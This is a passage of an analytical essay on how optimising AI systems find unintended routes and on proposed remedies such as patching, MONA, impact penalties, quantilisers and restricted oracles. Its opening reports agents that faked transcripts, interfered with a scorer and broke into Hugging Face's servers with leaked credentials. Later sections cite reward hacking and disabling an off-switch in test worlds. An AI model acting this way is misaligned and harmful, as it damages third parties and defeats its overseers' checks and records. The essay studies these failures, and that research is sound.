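According to Greenblatt's summary, within four hours the agents had a cheat that could produce the right flag for any task. But they had read the paper that describes the test, and inferred from it that the scorer would check their transcripts and disqualify any flag they had not obtained through the specified weakness. OpenAI had never implemented this check, and as far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, submitting the flag would have worked.

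The agents therefore spent days trying to fool a check that did not exist. They tried to replace the target software with an easier version, alter the records of what they had done, and interfere with the scoring. One agent coordinated much of this and sent out hundreds of assignments. Others ran experiments to get information for the rest, even though this would probably ruin their own chances of passing.

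The agents targeted Hugging Face because they hoped to find records there of other runs of the same test, which might reveal how the scorer worked. They searched for exposed Hugging Face credentials, and on 10 July one agent found working ones on the internet. Early the next day the same agent found a way to make the company's servers leak data, and by the afternoon another was running its own code on them. About 700 agents joined in, including more than 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand. Hugging Face's investigators later reconstructed around 17,600 actions.

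The agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected the research into cheating to be widely useful, and because they generally tended to help their "peers". This is strong evidence for the use claim in one setting. However, some agents gave up their chance of passing to help others, which does not fit the idea of an optimiser maximising its own score.

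The evidence on how far the agents could reach is mixed. They got much further into another company's systems than anyone at OpenAI had expected, but nothing they found there helped them with the scorer. Many of the runs ended early on 12 July, and Hugging Face cut off the rest the next day. By then the agents still had no general way past the check they were worried about. Details of this account may change, because the investigators had six days on site, could not question the main model, and relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

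### How far ahead the agents planned

The table compares the cases by chain length and feedback. Length is a rough estimate of the number of links, counting one each time the effect passes to a different component, program, organisation or person.

| Case | Links expected | Links on the route taken or attempted | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson's circuit | 2 | 3 | A measured score for every design |
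| Bird and Layzell's radio | 2 | 3 | A measured score for every design |
| Cheating in AISI's tests | Several | Probably 1 or 2 | The results of each command |
| Mythos 5 and the open-source project | Several | About 6; the maintainer stopped it at the third | Replies from real people |
| GPT-6 Astra in simulation | Several | About 6; the attack succeeded in 29.2% of runs | Replies from simulated people |
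| The Hugging Face attack | 3 | About 7; it failed at the fourth | The results of each command and messages from other agents, but no score |

Nobody planned the two circuits, since an evolutionary algorithm only keeps random changes that score well. The attacks through open-source software did involve planning. Inventing a supporter for a piece of code is useful only if somebody will have to approve the code later, so the agents were looking at least three or four links ahead. But they had a good deal of help, since people have carried out such attacks before and written about them at length. When the real maintainer objected, Mythos 5 changed its approach, as a closed-loop optimiser would.

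The Hugging Face attack had more steps than any other case, and no single agent seems to have planned it from the start. The search for credentials grew out of the research into the scorer, while most agents on the board were still working on other ideas. Hundreds of them changed direction after one agent found a way to get data out of the company's servers and another reproduced it. The board helped much as selection helps an evolutionary algorithm, by making one agent's discovery the starting point for the rest. The July agents may not have had to invent the idea of using a board. OpenAI has said that its agents were already using unsanctioned message boards in training in May, and training may have rewarded this.

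The attack also shows how missing feedback can mislead agents. The agents made rapid progress where they could see at once whether a command had worked. But they could not see how the scorer would judge them, and a single wrong inference about this led hundreds of them to take a long route when a short one was open. They tried to get the missing feedback by leaving automatic signals that would send back information after an agent had submitted its answer. An agent acting open-loop, without any feedback, would not have had that option.

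In each of these cases, the optimiser or selection corrected the course repeatedly, unlike in the story of the boxed AI and the tone of voice. This is weak evidence against the extreme version of the argument, because tests like these would rarely reveal a long plan made in advance. The runs last hours or days, so an agent has little reason to start a plan that would take a year to work. A plan made up of harmless-looking steps would also be harder to notice than AISI's incident, which was discovered because traffic was leaving through an anonymity network. Some records may be incomplete. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified what a command appeared to do in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though every instance they saw was small.

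### The searches that failed

Most of these routes come from settings with a very large number of attempts. Suppose any one attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a strange route that works. A hundred independent attempts would find one about 1% of the time, and 100,000 would almost certainly find one. Someone who hears only about the success therefore can't tell whether the optimiser was very ingenious or just made a lot of attempts.

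Reports of such routes are a sample skewed in more than one direction. Lehman and colleagues say that stories of evolutionary surprise rarely fit the usual format of a scientific paper and mostly circulate among practitioners, so many surprises probably go unpublished. Searches that find nothing are even less likely to be written up, and nobody tells stories about them either. Counts such as AISI's are more useful because they include the 112 runs in which agents took no unsanctioned action on the internet.

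The Hugging Face investigation is also unusually informative about failure. During the period it covers, the agents built easier versions of their target software but apparently never got the system to use them. They tried hard to trigger resets that would have erased recent records, but seem not to have succeeded. They learned to falsify new entries in their transcripts but found no way to rewrite old ones. These apparent failures occurred even though 1,200 agents were communicating constantly and getting immediate results from most experiments. OpenAI reports that agents compromised more of its infrastructure after 13 July, when the period under investigation ended, so some of these failures may have been temporary.

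One model's failure to find a route is weak evidence that the next will fail. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports on a test on a simulated company network in which AISI had planted no route. In the results, which AISI published in December, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra got through in every run they completed, by forming hypotheses and testing them. The network had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. Still, a route existed for all three models, and only the newer two found it.

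## What happens when a route is blocked or made worthless

When developers find an AI system taking a route they dislike, they can forbid it, but an optimiser then takes the highest-ranked remaining option. That option is often similar to the forbidden one, because whatever made the forbidden option score well usually makes similar options score well too. Developers can instead leave the route open and make it worthless by changing what the system gets credit for. This is harder, but it doesn't require listing every variant.

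### Patching one route at a time

*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, describes an imaginary AI that its programmers patch repeatedly. They have given it the goal of human happiness, and at first it organises files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the rubbish. After they improve it, it thinks of giving people heroin. The programmers notice the plan in time and subtract 100 points for any event in which the AI administers heroin.

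A slightly cleverer version turns to cocaine. The programmers penalise the other prohibited drugs, and it starts thinking about inventing a new one. They penalise forcing any psychoactive drug on people, and it plans to build a separate machine to do it. When they extend the penalty to machines, it plans to pay humans instead. When they extend the penalty to humans, it plans an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. The programmers then penalise persuading people to use drugs, and the AI goes back to the rubbish and all seems well. It keeps improving until the programmers can no longer edit it against its will. Then it notices that it could alter people's brains to produce extreme levels of their own opiates.

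In each round, the AI's objective U_i ranks some option X_i highest. The programmers add a penalty P_i that lowers X_i's rank, giving a new objective U_{i+1}, and the AI settles on something acceptable. When the AI next improves, it gains new options, and the highest-ranked one, X_{i+1}, resembles X_i but differs just enough to escape P_i. Good behaviour between rounds is therefore weak evidence that a penalty will keep working, because the AI may not yet have thought of the option that escapes it.

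A smaller example shows why some patches work. An online shop uses an AI system to increase the percentage of its reviews that give five stars. The system has five options and scores each by the percentage expected to result. An option loses 100 points if any patch covers it. Patch 1 covers writing reviews, and patch 2 covers paying non-customers to write them. Patch 3 covers every way of influencing a review except providing better goods and service.

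| Option | Original score | After patch 1 | After patch 2 | After patch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write fake reviews | 95 | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Pay strangers to write them | 92 | 92 | −8 | −8 |
| Refund customers who give five stars | 85 | 85 | 85 | −15 |
| Pack the goods better | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Change nothing | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| The system's choice | Fake reviews | Paid reviews | Refunds | Better packing |

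Patch 3 succeeds because it covers everything that ranks above better packing. The shop doesn't have to forbid bad options that rank lower. But if a later version of the system finds the option of turning away customers who usually leave harsh reviews, and predicts 88% from it, patch 3 fails as well, because a customer who is turned away writes no review for the shop to influence.

The shop could also have got better packing without forbidding anything. The three schemes lead better packing by 25, 22 and 15 points, so if a review site caught them often enough to lower each scheme's score by 26 points, packing would score highest. Rising costs have the same effect. Refunds already score ten points less than fake reviews, and if the next scheme scored 16 points less than refunds, it would fall below packing.

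### When patching works

Arbital expects the problem to recur only when three conditions hold. First, the system must choose actions by their consequences, or search in some other way that can find a similar option when one is blocked. Second, there must be so many options similar to the blocked one that the programmers can't be sure they have described them all. Third, the programmers must be unable to state exactly what they want.

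Tic-tac-toe has too few options for a player to find a substitute for the centre square. If the player's objective penalises that square, anyone can check the other eight and confirm that none has the same strategic value. Chess has far too many positions to check, but programmers can state exactly what counts as winning, so they don't need a growing list of patches to tell a good program which positions to aim for.

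Most tasks people want from a general AI system are unlike chess in this respect, and designers have to use a proxy, a reward that stands in for what they want. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, by Skalse, Howe and colleagues, calls a proxy ungameable if increasing the expected proxy reward can never decrease the expected true reward. The paper shows that overlooking fine distinctions between roughly equivalent outcomes usually fails to produce such a proxy. A patched objective is still a proxy, so it will usually remain gameable.

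*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a training method for avoiding such problems, also lists four requirements for the people doing the patching. Somebody must be able to tell that the behaviour was bad. The designers must find a fix that doesn't break the system, be able to switch the system off and replace it, and do all this before the system causes serious damage. Farquhar and colleagues think patching is usually reasonable today, but expect it to stop working once systems use strategies that people cannot understand.

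Arbital recommends listing what a system may do instead of what it may not. Such a whitelist rules out every unknown route, including the good ones. With a whitelist of "pack better, deliver faster", the shop would avoid bribery but would never learn that its product descriptions were causing most of the complaints.

### Learning the rule behind the patches

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, suggests another solution in *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*. In his example, a cleaning robot knocks over a white vase, so its owners add a patch that forbids it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one and a red one, and each breakage leads to another patch. Armstrong proposes having the robot treat the patches as examples and work out what they have in common. He hopes that a system told not to break vases, vacuum the cat or use bleach on paintings could infer that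 it shouldn't imprison small children. He leaves open whether any set of examples is rich enough for that, and whether the system would learn to manipulate the people who supply them.

Armstrong's readers disagreed about which rule a system would learn. One argued that neural networks tend to find the simplest rule that fits, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. Another replied that this fails badly when the unwanted rule is the simpler one. If people give rewards by pressing a button, "reward comes from the button" is a simpler rule than whatever they meant to reward. A third objected that a child whose grandfather shouts at him for breaking a white vase doesn't conclude that he may break other things. Armstrong appears to have said later in the comments that he no longer really agrees with the post, though he doesn't say which part.

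A language model that has learned from human writing starts out much closer to the child than to the robot, but its lessons may still not carry over fully to new situations. That may be why GPT-6 Astra improved far more in tests resembling a known incident than in realistic work. If OpenAI had trained against that incident, as the LessWrong critique suspects, the model learned more than a fix for that one case but did not fully learn the general rule.

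### Giving no credit for a route

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, by Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt, leaves the route open and removes the reward for taking it. The designer first marks part of the world as delicate, meaning that it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by changing it deliberately. A user's political beliefs are an example. An ordinary objective scores an action a by U(a, Z_a), where Z_a is the state of the delicate part after that action. The path-specific objective uses

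U(a, Z_ā),

where Z_ā is the state the delicate part would have been in if the system had taken some default action ā. The action still gets credit for its other effects.

In the paper's test world, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1 and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing on the short route, next to a river. A standard maximiser pushes the person into the river and collects the 10. The path-specific agent calculates the value of the short route as though the person were still standing there, gets zero, and takes the long route. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short route.

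The agent gives up nine points of reward. The designers wanted this because the reward didn't account for the person. In a simulated recommender system, path-specific training slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. Preferences still drifted because simulated users became keener on whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their tastes. Removing a system's incentive to change something is therefore enough only if the system is unlikely to damage it by accident.

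The method also needs a causal diagram of the situation and a way to estimate what would have happened under the default action. Beyond a single time step, experiments alone cannot in general identify these effects, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions. Long routes are therefore the hardest to treat this way. Someone must also list the delicate things. Listing them is better than listing forbidden actions, because a single entry removes the incentive for every route that passes through it, but a route through anything left off the list remains as attractive as before.

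### Crediting only what an overseer foresaw

Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA) instead shortens the period over which an action can earn reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what it does, the system learns to choose the action that maximises

r(s, a) + the expected sum of all later rewards,

where s is the current state. MONA replaces this with

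r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer has to make that estimate without seeing what actually happens. By the incentive criterion for causal diagrams, a system that maximises this sum has a reason to influence its present state and rewards but none to influence later ones. It could still try to fool the overseer about the current step. A boxed AI trained this way would earn nothing for a remark that led to a factory years later, unless the overseer had foreseen the factory and liked the idea.

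Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this in three settings, using the same rewards for MONA as for ordinary training. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests and then poor code that passed them. The MONA model earned less of the measured reward but did better on a separate set of good tests. In another setting, a model had to decide on loan applications without considering nationality. Its decisions still depended on nationality after ordinary training, but not after MONA training.

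The third setting was a small grid, where an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game as soon as it detected a box going in. Ordinary training taught the agent to block the camera with one box so that it could push both in and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) confirmed the contrast between ordinary training and MONA using the experiment's published data. The agent cheated 91.5% of the time after ordinary training and 0% of the time under MONA. MONA agents did what the designers intended 99.9% of the time.

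These results depend on how the overseer forms the approval. When Farquhar and colleagues based it on the outcome that a frozen copy of the model went on to produce, the cheating returned in the loan task. Heath replaced the perfect approval in the grid with a learned approximation. The best version never cheated, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath blames insufficient training, since the pilot ran for about 1,500 training steps, compared with around a million in the original.

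MONA gives up strategies that work for reasons nobody can foresee. The standard example is move 37 in the second game between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought it was a blunder, and a human overseer would be very unlikely to have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, with perfect optimisation, a MONA system does at least as well as the expert whose foresight is used for approval. They still don't recommend it for current systems, which they consider too weak to justify the loss of performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is more positive about short-sighted training, because it doesn't reduce performance over short periods.

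The method does not prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as writing code that checks for the expected test cases and prints their answers. Designers can reduce the problem by making each step too small to do unacceptable harm by itself, but that might severely restrict a very capable system.

### Penalising impact

An impact penalty charges an optimiser for changing the world, whatever route it uses. Attainable utility preservation (AUP), a well-known version, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals in addition to its real one. The agent doesn't pursue these goals, but it estimates how well it could achieve them. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give the formula as

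R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, a₀)| / Σ Q_i(s, a₀).

Here R is the ordinary reward and a₀ is a baseline action, usually doing nothing. Q_i is the score the agent could go on to get if auxiliary goal i were its real goal, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose there are three auxiliary goals, each with an attainable score of 10 if the agent does nothing. Plan A earns a reward of 5 and lowers one of these scores to 9. Plan B earns 6, but lowers one score to 4 and raises another to 18. With λ at 3, plan A is worth 4.9 after the penalty and plan B is worth 4.6, so the agent chooses plan A, which is less disruptive. With λ at 2, it chooses plan B. The penalty counts a rise in a score as much as an equal fall, so it also discourages the generally useful subgoals behind instrumental convergence, such as gaining money or computing power, which would raise many scores at once.

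*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) tested AUP in five small grid worlds. AUP passed all five, while an agent without a penalty failed three. Two rival penalties failed in a world where the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it breaks. They kept penalising the agent for the rescue after it had collected the reward, so it put the vase back on the belt and let it break. The penalties were meant to prevent damage but made damage the agent's best option, much as Arbital's patches made the next drug the best one. AUP avoids this by comparing each action with doing nothing from that moment on, so once the vase is safe, the agent gains nothing by putting it back.

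In another world, the agent could disable its own off-switch. Penalties that counted only lost abilities did not apply to this, because an agent loses no abilities by avoiding being switched off. Counting gains as well as losses solves the problem, but *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) points out that an agent penalised for every difference has more trouble bringing about changes that people want. A cure for a disease, for example, would change what a great many people could do.

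The overhead can be low in simple settings. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) used a single random auxiliary goal in larger worlds, and their agent still completed its task and avoided many side effects with what they call modest overhead. Overman and Bayati point out that the original method requires calculating the best attainable score for each auxiliary goal, provides no principled way to choose λ, and gives no guarantee about how often the agent will do harm.

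### Choosing among ordinary actions

A quantiliser limits how unusual an action can be. The designer starts with a distribution of actions, such as what people would do in the same position and how often. The quantiliser ranks these actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the method, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises it. If D(a) is the probability of action a in the original distribution, the quantiliser's probability Q(a) satisfies

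Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q.

With q at 0.1, the quantiliser has at most a one-in-100,000 chance of doing something that people do one time in a million. Its expected harm is also at most ten times that of copying people, even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. This partly restores the protection that the Outcome Pump had, where ordinary events remained more likely than freak ones.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilisers on three computer tasks with deliberately bad rewards. In one, a car was supposed to drive over a hill to a finish line but got its reward for being further to the right, and systems that maximised this reward parked on the right-hand hill. In another, a simulated hopping robot got its reward for leaning forward, and the maximising systems fell over. In the third, a pinball player got its reward for points, and the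 maximising systems trapped the ball between two bumpers to collect them, which the designer didn't want.

Judged by what the designer wanted, the quantilisers did better than the maximisers on all three tasks. A quantiliser clearly beat plain imitation of human players only in the hopping task, with q at 0.01. In the other two tasks, quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation. The theory had not predicted this pattern. Its guarantee requires that the unstated part of the designer's wishes can add only a limited amount to the stated reward, though it can subtract any amount. Only the pinball task met that condition.

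A quantiliser cannot choose a brilliant action that is absent from its starting distribution, and it rarely chooses one that is very rare there. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* predicts that any method that makes a system optimise less strongly will significantly reduce its performance, and gives this as a reason to doubt that such methods are worthwhile. This doubt seems justified for inventing new drugs or proofs, but less so for routine work where the top tenth of human choices is already good.

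MIRI also reports that quantilisers do badly in repeated games, and the formula suggests a related problem for long plans. If a quantiliser with q at 0.1 chooses each step separately, it can make each step up to ten times as likely as it is among people. Over twelve steps, a sequence could become up to 10^12 times as likely. Choosing whole plans keeps the factor at ten, but then the designer needs to know how often people make each whole plan. There are no data for a plan nobody has made before.

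### Do trained networks optimise over outcomes?

An evolutionary algorithm selected Thompson's circuit for what it could do, but the circuit did not select anything itself. Training selects a neural network by its rewards in much the same way, so the network may or may not rank outcomes when it acts. If it mostly acts from habit, it may keep taking a route after the reward for it is removed, and it may not switch to the nearest variant of that route when the route is blocked.

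Some recent results look like optimisation. In the loan task, ordinary training first produced a form of cheating that needed little coordination between the model's steps, and later a form that earned more reward, in which one step prepared for the next. *SpecBench* (2026) reports a similar trend in coding tasks where a system repeatedly revises its work against a visible score. The gap between that score and a hidden, more faithful one widened with further revisions. Having the system critique its own work helped in a narrow range of cases on one set of problems and did not help consistently on the other.

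Other results look more like habit than a search for any route to reward. During the loan experiments, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of one reward, so training encouraged the model to mention nationality in a summary that should have left it out. The results hardly changed. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality, and that this affected what it explored. In another experiment, two agents bidding in a series of auctions could have earned more by agreeing who would win each one at a low price. The agents tried several ways of doing this and got higher rewards, but drifted back to bidding against each other. The researchers suspect that their training set-up caused this, so it is only weak evidence of habit.

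*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming without Modifying the Specification* gives a clearer reason to doubt that the reward determines what a network learns. The method is to collect answers to prompts that discourage misbehaviour, then train the model as though the prompts had permitted it. The rewards stay the same, yet the model learns less cheating, such as overwriting the function that evaluates its code. The Hugging Face agents' readiness to help each other, even to their own disadvantage, supports the same doubt. Such a disposition can make a model behave better or worse than its reward alone would. Farquhar and colleagues warn that a model with a strong character might cheat in ways that MONA never encouraged.

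In a comment on the Arbital article, Paul Christiano wrote that a system built to maximise something while penalties rule out bad solutions "looks totally doomed", so he doubted that anyone would build one. He suggested that researchers who dismiss the problem may expect sophisticated AI systems not to pursue explicit goals. The article's author replied that advanced systems will probably maximise something over a large range of options, even if nobody designs them that way.

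Current agents fall somewhere between these descriptions. Their networks have many habits from human writing, but an agent that tries a command, reads the result and tries again is searching, whatever is happening inside the network. That is enough to meet Arbital's conditions. A developer who blocks one command during such a search should expect the agent to try a variant next, at least while it has attempts left and its goal hasn't changed.

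## How much influence can pass through an AI's outputs

Every route an agent might try has to go through its output channel. If the output is text, a reader has to act on it, and people often ignore or disbelieve messages. Someone who wants to limit the system's influence can also narrow the channel or check what comes through it.

### Counting messages

A channel of n bits can carry at most 2^n different messages. One bit is enough for a yes or no answer, five bits can distinguish 32 answers, and a four-digit combination takes about 13.3 bits because there are 10,000 possibilities. A system that sends a single five-bit message and then stops has 32 options, counting silence as one of them. If none of these options starts a route to a given outcome, the claim that a route exists is false for that outcome, however capable the system is.

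Suppose each message independently has a one-in-a-billion chance of being able to start a particular disaster. A five-bit channel has 32 possible messages, so the chance that at least one of them could start the disaster is about 3 in 100 million. A 30-bit channel has just over a billion possible messages, which raises the chance to about 66%. Computers usually store English letters in eight bits each, so 30 bits is less than four typed characters. Real messages are not independent draws, and most strings of four characters are meaningless. But a page of text allows so many possible messages that their number gives no reason to think none of them could start the disaster.

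Limiting the number of messages also doesn't limit how much each one can do. A shareholder who reads the word "sell" may sell a million pounds' worth of shares, and a single bit can get a factory built if a board has the plans and money ready and is waiting for a yes or no. The receiver supplies the energy and resources, so the danger of a narrow channel depends mostly on what its readers are already prepared to do.

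### Optimisation in bits

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, a post from 2008, Yudkowsky proposes a measure of how much an optimiser has achieved. It is the share of possible outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the optimiser got, converted into bits:

optimisation = −log₂(share of outcomes at least as good).

A thief who opens the bicycle lock has hit one setting in 10,000, which is 13.3 bits. If the lock is faulty and opens on ten settings, opening it is only about 10 bits. These figures would be the same if the lock protected a museum.

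The measured amount of optimisation depends on what would have happened anyway. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) compares several measures using a default distribution, which is the outcomes expected if the system does nothing or takes some standard action. If the owner leaves the lock on the right number half the time, an open lock is worth one bit. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that his measure ignores the number of trials. A thief who feels each dial and one who spends the afternoon on a blind search both score 13.3 bits, because the measure reflects how improbable the result is and not how much work it took to find.

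Suppose a system receives no input and sends an n-bit message, and each possible message leads to a definite outcome. The system can achieve at most n bits of optimisation over picking a message at random, because a random message has at least a 1 in 2^n chance of doing as well as the best one. If a one-bit message leads to a factory being built, that bit can't account for such an improbable arrangement of steel and concrete. The engineers who drew up the plans did the rest of the optimising.

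John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, asked how much more a system can do if it first observes something. He measures optimisation slightly differently, by how much the outcome would reveal about the system's goal. In a simple case, a lamp is on whenever two switches are in different positions. The system controls one switch, and the other is hidden and equally likely to be up or down. If the system can't see the hidden switch, the lamp is on half the time whatever it does. If it can, it can choose whether the lamp is on, so one bit of observation adds one bit of optimisation. Wentworth conjectured that each bit of observation can add at most one bit of optimisation.

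The conjecture is false. One counterexample is a channel that carries a million-bit message only if the sender includes the right 50-bit password. A system that has to guess succeeds about once in 10^15 attempts, so on average it gets about a billionth of a bit through. A system that knows the password gets all million bits through. Learning just the last bit of the password adds about half a million bits on average, because a system that knew the other 49 would guess right half the time.

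Locks of this kind are rare in nature but common in human institutions. A short string of characters gives access to a bank account or a company's servers. The attack on Hugging Face relied partly on credentials that an agent had found on the internet. Narrowing an output channel is therefore less useful if the system already has information that makes a short message powerful.

### Answers that change what they predict

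An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) cites a 2012 argument by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom that isolating an oracle offers little safety if its goals conflict with its users'. The paper also mentions performativity, where a prediction changes the outcome it is about.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw their money if the forecast worries them. If the AI publishes a probability p, the true probability becomes

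q = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Three forecasts, 10%, 60% and 90%, come true exactly. Suppose the AI's objective is the quadratic score, 2x − p² − (1 − p)², where p is its forecast and x is the probability it gave to what happened. This is a proper scoring rule, meaning that an honest forecast has the highest expected score as long as the forecast cannot affect the outcome. Here the forecast does affect the outcome, and the formula gives these results.

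| Published chance of a run | Actual chance of a run | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.844 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

A forecast of 100% scores best. It is slightly dishonest and almost certainly ruins the bank, though the objective has nothing to do with banks. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes the general incentive that an oracle scored on accuracy does better by making the world more predictable.

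Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the highest expected score is almost never honest when forecasts affect outcomes. If a question has two possible answers and the forecast has a limited effect on the outcome, designers can choose a scoring rule that brings the best-scoring forecast as close to honesty as they like. No scoring rule does this in general for questions with three or more answers. An honest forecaster could still choose 90% over 10%, so honesty alone would not be enough to protect the bank.

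A forecast's influence on events depends on the people who hear it. In *Predicting perverse donors*, Armstrong imagines a donor who has written a cheque for £1,000,000, asks the charity to predict the gift, and then gives £1 less than the prediction. The only accurate prediction is zero. Armstrong admits that real donors are rarely like this, and that most self-fulfilling predictions only nudge events that could have gone either way. He worries more about predictions that suggest a new course of action. For example, the owner of a profitable company asks an AI for next year's profit, hears "zero", assumes that the AI has foreseen some disaster, and closes the company.

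Armstrong also gives a stranger example in which the AI predicts a profit of £192,116,518,914.20. With the letters of the alphabet numbered from 1 to 26, the digits spell SUPERINT, and an owner who responded by building a superintelligence might make exactly that much. Fourteen digits carry about 46.5 bits, enough to hide advice in a profit forecast.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that anyone who asks about future risks wants warnings that prevent what they predict. Scoring predictions on accuracy penalises the warnings that work, because the predicted harm doesn't happen. Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, considers whether forecasts from an influential market oracle would likewise prevent what they predict.

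### Oracles with less reason to manipulate

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes two oracle designs. It makes the worst-case assumption that some possible answer would lead to the oracle's release and that the oracle would choose that answer if it could.

Their counterfactual oracle gets a reward only when nobody reads its answer.

1. People ask about something measurable, such as a company's profit, and the oracle writes an answer.
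2. With a small probability, an "erasure" hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system waits for the result and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
3. Otherwise the oracle shuts down with no reward, and people then read the answer.

The reward is I × S(F, o), where I is 1 if the answer is erased before anyone reads it and 0 otherwise, F is the true value, o is the answer and S is a proper scoring rule. The best answer is E(F | erasure), the expected value of F if nobody reads the answer. Manipulating readers earns nothing, because the reward is zero whenever anyone reads the answer.

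The drawback is that the oracle's answer describes what would happen if no one saw it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When a forecast was published, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would otherwise have made 6, the oracle learned to predict 6, and publishing that forecast raised the profit to 7.8. The only published forecast that would have come true for that company was 10.5. The oracle's error fell to zero on hidden answers but not on published ones.

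The design also restricts what people can ask. To learn whether a treatment works, they have to test it whenever an erasure occurs, because otherwise there is no outcome to score the oracle's prediction against. They must not put the question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first might anticipate this and predict a world where people read the second's answer. The same problem could arise if a rival organisation ran its own oracle. If erasures happen 1% of the time, the oracle gets feedback on one question in a hundred. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* avoids actual erasures by having them happen only in the model the oracle plans with, though the oracle then depends on that model being right.

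The low-bandwidth oracle picks from a list of answers that people consider safe. To make the list, they might estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones. Suppose they trust messages of up to five bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits to answer. They could ask two oracles for five bits each. This is safe if they can verify the first half before asking for the second, but otherwise each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message.

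A single oracle could do the same over several questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore insist that its objective include only the reward for its next answer. At five bits per answer, a thousand answers carry 5,000 bits, so over that many questions safety depends on the oracle's objective rather than on the limit per answer.

The low-bandwidth design does not prevent self-fulfilling answers, because people read every answer. An oracle asked to pick the best stock from a list can make a stock rise by naming it. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose best answer stays the same after people hear it. The design also requires someone to estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message without having seen one. That estimate will be wrong if a reader has the equivalent of a 50-bit password.

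### People as links

Today's AI systems work under no such restrictions, and hundreds of millions of people read their answers every week. How much a system can influence the world through these people depends partly on how well it can persuade them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared the persuasiveness of AI systems and skilled people in four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations.

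In three of the experiments, participants rated a British policy on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted about it for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI. The table gives the average shift compared with people who had chatted about a neutral topic. The tournament winners were the top 87 of 1,154 ordinary people. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues and had paid time to prepare.

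| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place, but didn't significantly improve their results. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

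In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity.

The AI's lead over the debaters depended on how much it could write and how fast. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. But the AI systems in these three experiments all had the same general instruction to persuade by giving information, so we can't tell from this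 result whether flattery or a long friendship would work better.

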